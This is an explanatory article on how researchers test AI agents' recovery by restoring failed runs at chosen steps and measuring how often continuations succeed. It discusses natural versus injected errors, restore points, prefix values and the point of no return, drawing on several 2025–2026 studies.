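# Testing how AI agents recover, using failures taken from real runs

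## What is a harvested failure, and how does a replay test work?

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step by running commands, editing files and clicking through windows. They make mistakes, but they can still recover if they notice a mistake and repair the damage. A replay test measures how often they do. The experimenter collects runs in which an agent went wrong, restores the computer to its state at the mistake, and lets an agent continue from there, usually several times. Each collected run is a *harvested failure*. It comes from an agent's real attempt at an ordinary task, not a staged mistake, and can be used to test the same agent or others. Researchers worked on the method in 2025 and 2026 after the company Letta reported, in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), that the models best at a task from a fresh start were not the best at rescuing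 a failed attempt.

### Agents, tasks and step budgets

An agent consists of a model, which chooses the next action, and a harness, ordinary software that executes the action and returns the result to the model. The environment is everything the actions can change, such as files, databases and installed programs. For a coding agent, it is usually a container, which is an isolated file system with its own programs. An experimenter can create, copy and delete containers.

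A benchmark task pairs an instruction with an automatic checker, a program that inspects the environment at the end and returns pass or fail. The agent's own claims do not count. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For coding tasks, the checker typically runs the project's tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

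Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a small invoicing program whose totals are sometimes a cent off when a discount applies. The fault lies in `money.py`, which rounds each line too early. The agent misreads the bug, and its run goes like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | Eight files, among them `money.py` and `invoice_page.py` |
| 2 | Open `invoice_page.py` | The code that prints the total |
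| 3 | Conclude that the printing is at fault; edit `invoice_page.py` to round differently | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests for the invoice page | All pass |
| 5 | Submit | The run ends, and the checker's hidden tests of the totals fail |

Each row is one step, consisting of an action and what the agent observed after it. The five rows together form the *trajectory*, the full record of the run. The *step budget* limits how many steps an agent may take, say 20 here, so that a run always ends. Agents usually choose their words and actions with some randomness, so a second attempt at the same task may open `money.py` first and succeed. An agent therefore has a pass rate on each task, and a single run is only one sample of its performance.

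### Why success from a clean start does not isolate recovery

Most benchmarks use a *clean start*, meaning an ordinary run from the task's initial state with no record of earlier work. Agents sometimes recover from mistakes during these runs, but the final score combines that skill with the skill of avoiding mistakes. For example, two agents could each pass 60 runs in 100 but differ greatly in how well they recover. Assume that a run without a mistake always passes. Agent A makes mistakes in 40 runs and never recovers. Agent B makes mistakes in 80 runs and recovers in half of them, so it passes 20 runs without a mistake and 40 by recovering.

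Reading through trajectories and counting the repairs is a poor way to gather evidence about recovery. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that operate phones, gives three reasons: failure states turn up only by chance, reaching each one takes a full run, and a single pass or fail hides the steps at which the agent recovered or didn't. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) is designed around another problem, which is that different agents make different errors at different moments. If one agent repairs a misnamed file and another fails to retrieve a deleted database, we can't tell which is better at recovery. To compare them, both have to face the same error from the same state.

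This also happens in practice. Lim and colleagues point to systems that save money by giving easy tasks to a small model and handing over to a stronger one when the small model stalls. The stronger model then has to deal with mistakes it did not make. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a user who opens a new session on code that an earlier agent declared finished.

### From a failed run to a score

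One or more *source models* first attempt a set of tasks from a clean start while the experimenter records every action and observation. The experimenter does not tamper with the environment, so any mistake is a *natural error*, meaning it came from the agent's own choice of action. (Some papers call this a "policy-induced error"; a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.) An *injected error*, by contrast, is a fault or wrong action that the experimenter put into the run.

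Next the experimenter keeps the runs that went wrong, though studies use different rules for selecting them. For *Recovery-Bench*, Letta kept the runs in which a weaker model failed the task. Li and colleagues keep a failed run only if the agent also submitted its work as complete. Dokme and colleagues also look for errors in successful runs, since an agent can pass the checker and still leave damage behind. The invoice run qualifies under all three rules.

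The experimenter then chooses a *restore point*, the step of the recorded run at which the *recovering model*, the model being tested, takes over. The recovering model may be the source model itself. The obvious restore point is the end of the run, but the experimenter can also go back to the mistake. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, go back to the mistake in GUI-RobustEval, a test for agents that work through a desktop's windows and menus. They have human experts find the root-cause error, the action that set off the failure. *Error depth* is the number of recorded steps replayed after that action before the recovering model takes over. In the invoice run, the root-cause error is the edit at step 3. Depth 0 puts the recovering model right after the edit, and depth 1 puts it after step 4, when it has also seen the invoice-page tests pass. Finding the root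 cause takes care, because the first visible sign of trouble may come long after the error.

After choosing a restore point, the experimenter rebuilds the environment. *Action replay* re-executes the recorded actions from the initial state, which here means starting a fresh container with the original invoicing program and repeating steps 1 to 3. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the environment, such as a container image or a virtual machine, that the experimenter can load directly. The two methods work well together. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replay a coding agent's commands in a fresh container, compare each new observation with the recorded one, and then save the container as an image for later use.

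A replay test must also set how much of the earlier run, if any, the recovering model sees. The record of earlier steps shown to it is called the *inherited history*. Models use different formats for their own past actions, so the record needs some translation when it passes from one model to another. Lim and colleagues store it in a neutral form and rewrite it for each recovering model. Bu and colleagues similarly reduce each step to a summary and an executable command, then convert it back to the agent's own format.

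The recovering model then runs from the restore point to the end of the task. Each such run is called a *continuation*, and it starts in its own copy of the restored environment so that damage from one doesn't carry over to the next. When Shen and colleagues resume a model on its own trajectory, they give it the recorded messages with nothing added, a new random seed and the rest of its step budget. The invoice agent would continue at step 4 with 17 steps left. For tasks that involve a customer, *SecondChance* uses a simulated user who answers live, because the recovering model may ask questions that the source model never asked.

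Finally, the task's own checker scores the result. The *recovery rate* is the share of continuations from restore points that complete the task, so 5 passes in 20 continuations make a rate of 25%. This rate doesn't show whether the model corrected its original error. A recovering model might fix `money.py` but leave the needless edit in `invoice_page.py`, and it would still pass if the hidden tests cover only the totals. It might also undo the edit but submit without finding the real fault, which would correct the error but fail the task. Dokme and colleagues therefore score correction and task success separately.

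Continuations also allow a more exact statement of how much a given step cost. Write $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps (the instruction plus every action and observation so far), $B$ for the step budget, and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Shen and colleagues define the *prefix value* as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t,\ \text{agent},\ \text{remaining budget } B - t\,],$$

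the probability that a given agent, resumed after step $t$ with its remaining budget, completes the task. At $t = 0$ this is the pass rate from a clean start. At the last step it is 0 or 1, because the outcome is settled. Suppose the invoice agent passes 12 of 20 clean starts, 11 of 20 continuations after step 2, and 3 of 20 after step 3. Its estimated prefix value goes from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.15. Opening the wrong file cost next to nothing, and the edit did nearly all the harm.

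The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the agent's prefix value stays below a small threshold, at a stated confidence. Shen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.15 and 95% confidence. The confidence level is needed because a few failed continuations in a row could come from a hopeless position or from one that the agent escapes a quarter of the time. The prefix value and the point of no return both depend on the agent and its budget, so a larger model may easily recover from a position that is hopeless for a small one.

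### The damaged environment and the misleading history

After step 4, the invoice agent's mistake exists in both the container and the trajectory. In the container, the edited `invoice_page.py` now rounds a number it should only print. The trajectory contains the agent's diagnosis that the printing code is at fault, along with passing tests that appear to confirm it. The diagnosis does harm only if the recovering model relies on it, while the edit stays in the container either way.

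Letta's term "context pollution" covers both the environment and the history, but experiments need to distinguish them because experimenters control each separately. Li and colleagues give the recovering model only the damaged environment and the original request, so it doesn't learn that an earlier attempt failed. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted work, and calls the source and recovering models "predecessor" and "successor". It holds the repository fixed and varies only the account of earlier steps that the successor receives. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) alters the history but leaves the error in the environment, and its title states the result.

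The inherited history is partly contamination, but it is also the best evidence of what the source model did. An agent that reads step 3 knows which file to fix, while an agent without the history finds a tidy repository and has to work out that something in it is wrong. The history matters even more when the damage isn't visible. Lim and colleagues note that a phone's screen doesn't show the contents of an app's database. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a desktop, where an agent has changed a hidden configuration file and the screenshot looks exactly as before.

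### Going onward and going back

A recovering model that goes *onward* starts in the damaged state and has only its own actions to get out of it. In the invoice example, it must doubt the diagnosis, undo or work around the edit, and find the fault in `money.py`. In *rewinding*, software outside the model returns the environment, and normally the history too, to a point before the error. The agent is back at step 2 with an untouched `invoice_page.py`, and if it now succeeds, it does so by trying again rather than by repairing the damage.

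A replay test is easy to confuse with a rewind because both use the same mechanism. They differ in where the experimenter stops. A test of onward recovery restores the run to a step *after* the mistake to recreate the damage.

An agent cannot always recover by continuing from the point of failure. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on an astronomy software library in which the agent had to preserve six deliberately malformed image files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the lost originals. Restarting from scratch would restore the files but discard the agent's good repairs to the library. The paper's system instead lets the agent choose an earlier point, restores both the files and the agent's context to that point, and adds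 a note on what went wrong. Apart from the agent's context, the system restores only the working directory, so it cannot undo a network request.

These papers use the word "recovery" differently. Bang and colleagues use it only when an agent returns the environment to an earlier intact state and then resumes the task. They call continuing without that return "reflection". Their recovery scores therefore count successful returns to the earlier state, whereas a recovery rate counts finished tasks. Lim and colleagues restore the same run just before and just after its first error, and the difference between the two success rates shows how much the error reduces the chance of success.

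## How do natural errors differ from injected ones?

An experimenter can inject an error in seconds by deleting a file or making a tool return a timeout. Collecting natural errors from real runs takes far more work. To obtain 80 human-verified test cases, Lim and colleagues ran six phone agents on 112 tasks each and reviewed all 672 trajectories by hand, step by step. This effort is worthwhile only if agents' own mistakes differ from injected ones in ways that affect recovery.

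The invoice example suggests how natural and injected errors might differ. An experimenter who wanted to break that run would probably damage `money.py`, and the next command would reveal the damage. The agent got no such warning of its own mistake, because all the tests it ran afterwards passed.

### Kinds of error and how long they stay hidden

Bu and colleagues checked whether agents' errors resemble those in existing training data. They collected about 1,500 trajectories from 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, and had a model that reads screenshots label the type of each root-cause error. For 300 failed trajectories, experienced annotators marked the earliest step at which the root cause could be identified. The error's delay is the number of steps from the root cause to that point. The experimenter chooses the error depth but not the delay.

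The researchers then labelled three training datasets in the same way. AgentTrek contains runs in which agents followed web tutorials, AgentNet contains human demonstrations, and GUI-Reflection contains synthetic errors. The errors in these datasets were mostly slips in carrying out a single action or mistakes typical of people, and most could be identified immediately. The agents' own failures more often involved misreading the screen, planning badly, or both, and could take several steps to become apparent.

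In one of their examples, an agent had to install an editor extension from a local file. It opened the Extensions view but didn't notice that it had. It tried to click the icon again, hit the File menu instead, and searched there for the install command. Finally, it tried to open the extension as an ordinary document. An experimenter could easily inject the missed click, but the misreading before it and the futile search after it are harder to invent.

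The size of the gap is hard to judge because the paper's text describes it without percentages. The errors in GUI-RobustEval give a rough idea. Its failures carry 518 labels across 11 error types, and one failure can carry several labels. Inaccurate clicks and drags are the most common type, with 105 labels. Together with wrong buttons, actions that had no effect and typing errors, they account for 258 labels, about half the total. The other half includes skipped steps, unsuitable commands, work on the wrong file or cell range, and misread instructions. Simple slips are therefore common among natural errors too. Existing training data under-represents the other types, and agents recover from those errors less often.

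This comparison doesn't establish a general difference between natural and injected errors. Only GUI-Reflection contains synthetic errors, so much of the contrast is between agents' mistakes and people's. The comparison also reflects which errors dataset builders have chosen to include so far. An experimenter who knew that agents often misdiagnose bugs could inject a misdiagnosis. Harvesting is valuable partly because experimenters can learn from it which errors to inject.

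Another problem with the delays is that the annotators looked only at failed runs. An agent is more likely to repair an error it can see at once, and a run with a repaired error may well succeed and drop out of the sample. Failed runs should therefore contain more errors that show up late than agents' runs in general do. This may be acceptable for a recovery test, since the errors that agents miss are the ones that need study, but the labelled delays don't describe all agent mistakes.

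Bu and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters for training. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples each. The copy trained only on human demonstrations without corrections passed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks from a clean start. Replacing 10,000 of these demonstrations with examples of people correcting their own errors raised this to 16.1%, while replacing them with corrections of agents' errors raised it to 18.8%. The errors may not account for the whole gain, because other models produced many of the agent corrections using written advice about what had gone wrong. The two sets therefore also differ in how the corrections were made.

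### Reward models trained on injected errors

Lim and colleagues approached the question through reward models. A reward model scores each action an agent might take, and developers use the scores to train agents. To test one, they show it two possible next actions in the same situation and check whether it scores the better action higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

Lim and colleagues trained their reward models on UI-Genie, a dataset for phone agents. They report that its wrong actions were made by corrupting correct ones in clean trajectories. In each pair of actions, the phone is therefore in a sound state and the only error is in one of the two actions. Two reward models trained to compare actions ranked 90.4% and 91.5% of 1,000 held-out pairs of this kind correctly. On 100 pairs that Lim and colleagues built from real agent runs, the same models ranked 49% and 52% correctly.

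A score of 52 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 62%, so chance can't explain the fall from 90%. It is harder to tell whether natural errors caused the fall, because the new pairs also differ from UI-Genie's in other ways.

To build each pair of actions, Lim and colleagues restored a phone to a recorded state and had five models each propose a next action. They executed each proposal and had the same panel of 12 agents continue from the result. An action's score was the number of agents that then completed the task. For each state, they kept the highest- and lowest-scoring actions if the scores differed by at least two. Both actions in a pair were therefore proposed by a real agent, and the worse one may still be reasonable. UI-Genie instead pairs a correct action with a spoiled version of it, which probably makes the choice easier.

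Two of their results suggest that this change in construction explains much of the fall. First, 28 of the 100 pairs start from error-free states, and each reward model ranked only 17 of them (61%) correctly. If broken states were the main difficulty, the models should have done nearly as well on these pairs as on UI-Genie. On the 72 pairs that start from an error, they ranked 32 (44%) and 35 (49%) correctly. Both models did better on the error-free pairs, as expected, but with only 28 such pairs the difference could easily be chance.

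Second, a model with no reward training also did much worse on the new pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model for Lim and colleagues' reward models, can rank two actions by how likely it would be to take each. It ranked 74.7% of UI-Genie pairs correctly and 52% of the new ones. Training on corrupted actions can't explain this drop, since the base model had no such training.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Half of the pairs have the minimum margin of two successes out of 12. Suppose that several actions are equally good, that eight panel agents always get the same result, and that the other four each succeed half the time. Two such actions would still differ by two or more successes in 29% of cases, and the best and worst of five would differ by at least that much in about 81%. A label produced this way is random, so even a perfect reward model would agree with it only half the time.

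The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a reward model can be very good at detecting corrupted actions and still be unable to choose between the actions that agents actually consider. Researchers could test whether natural errors add to the difficulty by building pairs from injected errors with the same five models and the same panel.

A training experiment by Lim and colleagues gives stronger support for harvesting. They trained a small model with one of these reward models and 2,400 samples, and varied the situations in which it practised. Starting from first-error states, the model succeeded 21.5% of the time before this training, 16.9% after practising on UI-Genie's situations, and 30.8% after practising on recorded first-error states. The reward model was the one that got 49 of the 100 pairs right. The gain would be surprising if that reward model ranked recovery actions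 no better than chance, which is another reason to doubt that the 100 pairs fully capture what it can do.

### What injection does better

The experimenter chooses where an injected error occurs, so nobody has to search a long trajectory for it. The experimenter can also choose how severe the error is and whether the agent can work around it. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to test agents whose tools fail. Its software sits between the agent and its tools and can block a call or alter the response.

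When faults are random, it is hard to tell an agent's skill from its luck. An agent that retries every failed call will look capable if the fault happens to clear, while another may respond sensibly and still fail because the fault persists. Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what recovery will require. In some runs the original tool stays usable and retrying can work. In others they block one tool for the whole run, and the agent must switch to an equivalent, such as searching for a product by name when the product-details tool is down. They can also block every useful tool, and then the agent should stop and escalate. They use these impossible runs only for training, because the benchmarks' checkers give no credit for stopping correctly.

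Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of triggering a random fault, up to five in a run. The experimenters can run the same tasks with and without faults to measure the faults' effect. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, the pass rate fell in 69 of 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. They can also vary how often faults occur. As they raised the share of fault-free calls from 60% to 95%, a model they had trained and equipped for recovery stayed 9.0 to 22.2 points ahead of the original.

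Injection also makes it easier to give every model the same problem. A blocked tool returns the same refusal to any model that calls it. The random faults are the same only in their rate, because each model makes different calls. The experimenter can add the fault during a run instead of rebuilding a recorded state, which sometimes fails in harvested tests.

But these faults test only part of what an agent needs to recover from a natural error. Six of the nine types, such as timeouts and expired credentials, return an explicit failure and leave the environment unchanged, so the agent knows something went wrong and has no damage to undo. The other three types are silent, meaning the tool works normally but the agent receives incomplete, outdated or false data. These are closer to the invoice example because the agent may act on a false belief. Even then, the false information came from outside,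 so the agent has no earlier reasoning of its own to defend.

Harvested tests aren't entirely natural either. Bu and colleagues correct unrelated mistakes before the root-cause error, so that each test contains one known problem. Lim and colleagues remove the source model's stated purposes from the inherited history, because these would pass its plan on to the recovering model. In the invoice run, this would remove the belief that the printing code was at fault but leave the edit in place. Both changes make the test easier to interpret, but they remove some of what makes real failures confusing.

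### Drift from a successful run

Bang and colleagues' design falls between harvesting and injection. Their framework, RETRACE, starts from a model's own successful runs on desktop tasks. They replay each run's actions three times and keep the run only if all three replays succeed. This removes about a third of the candidates and leaves runs they can reproduce with some confidence. The replays also show that the chosen state is sound and that the recorded actions lead from there to a finished task.

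They then restore the run to an intermediate step and have a copy of the same model lead it off course. The copy takes one wrong action in the short version of the test and up to five in the long version. One model gets two actions in the short version because it tends to begin by taking a screenshot. The recovering model takes over from the resulting state.

The copy drifts because it is instructed to, so the drift isn't a natural error. Its prompt includes the correct next action and instructions to do something different that leads to an unrelated state, including "Do not make a minor mistake". In the invoice example, such a model might close the editor and open a music player. It would be unlikely to make a plausible edit to the wrong file, which is the kind of mistake a harvest is meant to capture.

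Case selection widens this difference. Bang and colleagues discard cases in which the screen looks too similar before and after the drift, which tends to exclude errors that cause hidden damage. They also require the drifted state to fail the task's checker, but a half-finished task would usually fail anyway, so the requirement does little to show that the drift caused harm.

RETRACE is well suited to the narrower question of whether a model can return the environment to an earlier state. Testing this requires a known target state and a reliable way to check the result. A run that has replayed successfully three times provides both, whereas a harvested failure may contain no state from which anyone knows how to finish the task. But each model in RETRACE faces drifts from its own successful runs, so the models don't all face the same errors. A score on these drifts also doesn't predict how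 a model would handle its own mistakes, because a large, deliberate detour is easier to notice than a plausible wrong edit and may be harder to undo.

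## Where in a failed run should the test begin?

What a replay test measures depends on where in the failed run it begins. Existing tests begin at the end of the run, at its first error, or a fixed number of steps after the root cause. An experimenter can also measure where the agent's chance of success fell and begin the test there. This takes far more resources, but it has shown that the steps people and models label as mistakes are often not the steps where the chance of success fell.

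### The end of the run

If the test starts at the end of the failed run, nobody has to label the step that went wrong. This starting point also suits tests of handed-over work, such as *SWE-Residual*, which starts from the code the earlier agent submitted.

If the test begins at the end of the failed run, the recovering model inherits everything that followed the mistake. One agent may misdiagnose a bug at step 10 and submit at step 15, while another makes the same misdiagnosis and keeps editing files until step 90. The longer run leaves much more to clean up, so a low recovery rate from its final state is a poor measure of how hard the original mistake was to repair.

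The experimenter also has to choose a new step budget, because the recorded run is over. Sometimes a few extra steps would be enough to finish the task. In one run that Shen and colleagues examined, an agent with a budget of 100 steps was repairing Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. All 8 continuations from step 96 passed, but the recorded run used up its last four steps and failed. A test that starts from its final state might measure little more than whether the recovering model could finish the work.

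### The first error

Lim and colleagues begin at the first error, which they define as the earliest action that fails to advance the task. That error changes the state the agent works in afterwards, so a later misstep may be a consequence of it. First errors tend to come early. The researchers restored 65 phone cases by action replay and could go back five steps before the error in only 21 of them. A test that begins at the first error therefore often starts near the beginning of a task, and the agent inherits only a short history.

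Reviewers need rules for what counts as an error, and Lim and colleagues distinguish three types. *Stagnation* means repeating an action that has already failed, such as swiping again at a list that doesn't move. A *direction* error is an action that works but leads away from the goal. In one run, the agent needed 29 October, which was already on the screen, but it moved the calendar forward to November. In an *execution* error, the agent chooses the right control but gets the wrong result. For example, one agent entered 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35.

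These rules affect the restore point. Opening a wrong menu is not an error if the agent can back out, and stagnation begins only when the agent repeats the failed action. A stricter reviewer would place the first error earlier in both cases. For the 80 human-verified cases, the researchers excluded trajectories whose only error came at the first or last step.

Lim and colleagues built a larger set of 312 cases with an automatic pipeline. Both of its stages use Google's Gemini Flash 3.0. A detector reads the actions and up to ten screenshots at a time, and proposes possible errors. A verifier then checks each proposal against the screen that followed, and the earliest one that passes is taken as the first error. Compared with human labels, 90.8% of the steps the pipeline marked as errors were correct (step-level precision), but it found only 50.8% of the errors (recall).

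The researchers chose this balance because a missed error loses them a test case, while a false label puts every recovering model at a restore point where nothing has gone wrong. If the same precision holds across the larger set, about 29 of the 312 cases have a false label.

Low recall can also mislabel test cases, not just lose them. If a run contains two errors and the pipeline misses the earlier one, it marks the later error as the first. The recovering model then starts with an additional, unrecorded mistake, which makes the case harder than its label indicates.

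Even a correctly labelled first error may have nothing to do with the failure. An agent might type a wrong date, correct it at once, and fail much later for another reason. A test that begins at the date error measures recovery from a mistake the source model could already fix.

### A fixed distance after the root cause

In GUI-RobustEval, Bu and colleagues start from the root-cause error, so a harmless slip before it doesn't count. By varying the error depth, they can test the same mistake right after it happens and again after the source model has built on it.

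However, the damage can differ between cases with the same depth. After a wrong diagnosis, one agent may spend three steps reading files, while another spends them overwriting a spreadsheet. Both cases have depth 3, but only the second requires repair. Depth is most informative when the experimenter compares several restore points within the same run, because the task and root cause stay the same. Comparing different runs at one depth mixes the effect of the error with the effect of what the agent did next.

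The labelling also affects the steps before the root cause, because Bu and colleagues repair unrelated earlier mistakes. If the invoice agent had accidentally renamed a file at step 1, the repaired test would leave out the renaming but keep the wrong edit at step 3.

As a result, the recovering model starts from a natural root-cause error, but the path to that error is partly artificial. This matters most if the earlier mistake helped to cause the later one. For example, an agent that misnames a file may read the wrong contents and so reach a wrong diagnosis. An expert who sees no connection would remove the misnaming and leave a wrong diagnosis with no apparent cause. The repair also means the model doesn't have to deal with several faults at once. Lim and colleagues' test has the same gap because it covers only first errors, and they list chains of interacting errors as an open problem.

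Both kinds of label depend on someone reading the record of a finished run. That person can see what the agent did next, but not what it would have done in another attempt from the same point. The only way to find out is to continue the run from there several times.

### Measuring the fall in the chance of success

Shen and colleagues use continuations to measure how much each step cost. The *drop* at step $t$ is the fall in the prefix value, the agent's chance of success if it resumes from that point:

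$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

The drops over a whole run add up to the difference between its first and last prefix values:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(h_0) - V(h_T).$$

In a failed run $V(h_T) = 0$, so the drops add up to the pass rate from a clean start. Dividing each drop by that pass rate gives each step's share of the loss. In the invoice example, the wrong edit at step 3 accounts for 0.40 of the 0.60 lost, or two thirds. A negative drop means the step improved the agent's chances.

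The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop, here step 3. It did most of the harm, but it isn't necessarily the point of no return. The invoice agent passed in 3 of 20 continuations after step 3, which is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 32%, well above the 15% threshold. Twenty continuations are therefore too few to show that the agent could no longer recover.

The drop in prefix value compares the action the agent took with what the same agent would do on average from that point, so a habitual mistake produces almost no drop. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses a certain bug in 19 of 20 attempts and then always fails. Its prefix value is at most 0.05 before the mistake, so the mistake can lower it by at most 5 percentage points. A programmer would still call the misdiagnosis the reason for the failure. The prefix value shows where this agent's chances changed, but a small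 drop doesn't mean the action was right.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified. Their main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in a minimal harness with a budget of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks 8 times each. The researchers took failed runs only from tasks that the agent had solved in 2 to 6 of its 8 attempts, because an agent that never solves a task has no chance of success to lose. They obtained curves for 47 failed runs, and each curve required several hundred continuations.

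In one of these runs, the agent was fixing the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library matplotlib:

| Step | What happened | Continuations that passed after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent read the code of the `SubFigure` class | 9 of 32 |
| 6 | It decided that another class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and searched for it | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | It first stated the wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
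| 23 | It made its first edit to the repository | Not reported for this step |
| 31 | The first visible sign of failure appeared | Not reported for this step |
| 49 | It ran tests, which passed | 0 of 16 |
| 57 | The run ended in failure | None possible |

The measured success rate fell from 28% to zero at step 6, when the agent only searched for a file and changed nothing in the repository. The drop came from the idea behind the search, which the agent followed for the rest of the run. The agent first damaged code at step 23, and the first visible failure came at step 31.

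Even this curve is somewhat uncertain. The agent solved the task in only 2 of 8 ordinary attempts, so its success rate had little room to fall, and the smoothed curve starts at 18% rather than 28%. In a coarser check, Shen and colleagues ran 8 continuations from each of a few points, allowing each a full 100 steps, and the largest drop appeared at step 41. The much larger counts at steps 5 and 6 make a real fall there likely, but the check shows that the location of the largest drop can easily change.

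Most failures had no single turning point. Shen and colleagues found 30 gradual declines and 17 sharp ones, counting a decline as sharp if one drop made up at least half of the total fall. In a gradual decline, any single restore point captures only part of what went wrong.

### Labelled mistakes and measured drops

Shen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the damaging steps by reading the runs. Four OpenAI models each read the 47 failed runs and named the earliest mistake or answered that there was none. In 188 answers, the models named the decisive step only 7 times. They named an earlier step 67 times and a later step 88 times, including 43 after the point of no return. In the other 26 answers, they reported no mistake.

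The decisive step is a difficult target because its measured location is uncertain. In simulations based on the 47 curves, the researchers' full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even a perfect judge should therefore agree with the measurement in only about a quarter of cases, but the actual judges agreed in 4%.

A more direct comparison doesn't require the decisive step. Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations from just before each labelled step and 16 from just after it. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the measured success rate was no lower after the step. The judges often chose the same step, so the 162 labels cover 95 distinct steps. Of those, 64 showed no drop, 27 showed a drop of less than 20 percentage points, and 4 showed a larger drop.

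Some of the two thirds of labelled actions that showed no drop may still have been harmful. A label after the point of no return can't show much of a drop, because the agent's chance of success is already near zero. But even if all 43 such labels are among the 107 that showed no drop, 64 of the remaining 119 labels (54%) also showed none. Sampling error can also hide a drop. If the true success rate falls from 50% to 35%, a comparison of two sets of 16 continuations will show no drop about a quarter of the time. The measurements can rule out large drops at most labelled steps, but not small ones. Some labels may also correctly identify habitual mistakes, which barely change the prefix value.

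The judges also marked mistakes in successful runs. The two newest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each did so in 8 of 10. Some of these may be real mistakes that the agent later repaired, but the judges' instructions were to mark an error that contributed to a wrong outcome, and these runs succeeded.

Human labels did not clearly do better. One annotator with a software background read 30 of the failed runs and marked a mistake in 23. Two of these labels fell on the decisive step or within the short interval that contained it, while 10 came after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues had measurements for 10 of the labels, and 5 showed no drop. We can't judge from one person's labels on coding runs how accurate the experts were in AndroidFlux or GUI-RobustEval, where the tasks and rules differ. But the labels show that careful reading alone is weak evidence that a step caused the failure.

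A second, smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results on 60 failed runs. At 63% of the labelled steps, the success rate did not fall, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. Both agents are Qwen models in the same harness, so the finding still needs testing on other kinds of agent.

An experimenter can still compare models using a labelled error as the restore point, because every model starts from the same state even if the label doesn't mark the most damaging step. The label becomes a problem when the experimenter interprets the score as recovery from that particular error. The experimenter can check that interpretation by running continuations from just before and just after the step. Lim and colleagues' before-and-after comparison shows whether the labelled errors are harmful on average, but not whether each one is.

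The curves also affect what an experimenter has to restore. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the repository. Edits made up 6% of decisive steps, compared with 31% of the steps judges labeled. Judges tend to notice when an agent acts on a wrong idea, but its chances of success often fall earlier, when it adopts the idea. A restore point at the decisive step will therefore usually contain undamaged code and a misleading history. If the experimenter withholds the history, the recovering model gets the original task with fewer steps left. A test that gives the model only the environment has to begin later, after the wrong idea has led to a wrong edit.

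### Past the point of no return

If the source agent resumes after its point of no return, its recovery rate will be close to zero almost by definition. A test that begins there can't detect a modest improvement in the same agent, since the old and new versions may both fail all 20 continuations. Starting between the decisive step and the point of no return leaves more room for the score to change. The gap between them is often narrow. Its median length was 6 steps across the 47 runs, with medians of 2 steps for sharp declines and 13 for gradual ones.

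Another agent may still succeed from the same state. In one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent's estimated success rate fell from about 65% to zero at step 19, although all four judges found no mistake in the run. The agent didn't edit the repository until step 22, so the code was still intact at step 19. Shen and colleagues then gave the agent 8 clean starts with 81 steps each, the same number it had left at step 19, and seven passed. The repository and the number of steps left were the same, so apart from any scratch files, only the history can explain the difference. A model that didn't rely on the earlier reasoning might have solved the task without undoing anything.

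Shen and colleagues did not hand these runs to a different agent, but Lim and colleagues made comparable handovers on phones. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, recovered from none of the 9 errors of its own that the researchers restored by replay. Three systems that add explicit checking and replanning recovered from an average of 55.6% of the same errors. Nine cases are too few to show that the small model had passed a point of no return, as its true recovery rate could be above 20%. But they show how much the chance of recovery depends on which system takes over.

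A run can also recover after the step identified as its point of no return. The definition requires the prefix value to stay low at every later step, but the researchers' procedure doesn't check them all. In the Sphinx run, it placed the point of no return at step 76, even though all 8 continuations from step 96 passed. The recorded run had apparently escaped from a position in which the agent nearly always failed, but then ran out of steps. An experimenter who wants to rely on the point of no return should therefore sample later steps too.

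Starting over may be the better option long before a position becomes hopeless. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which a clean start with the remaining budget would raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. They found a restart point in 30 of the 47 runs, at step 7 on average. When they restarted the agent with the steps it had left, 39% of 240 runs passed, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. A replay test that begins after the restart point and doesn't let the agent start over can still measure repair, but its score is a poor guide to what a system that was free to restart could achieve.

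### Failure by harmful action and failure by stopping

In some states, no agent can succeed because the environment no longer allows it. In the *AgentRewind* example, the agent overwrote six image files, and no later agent could have recreated their exact contents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how often an agent makes its goal impossible to reach in this way. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and the checker examines the final database.

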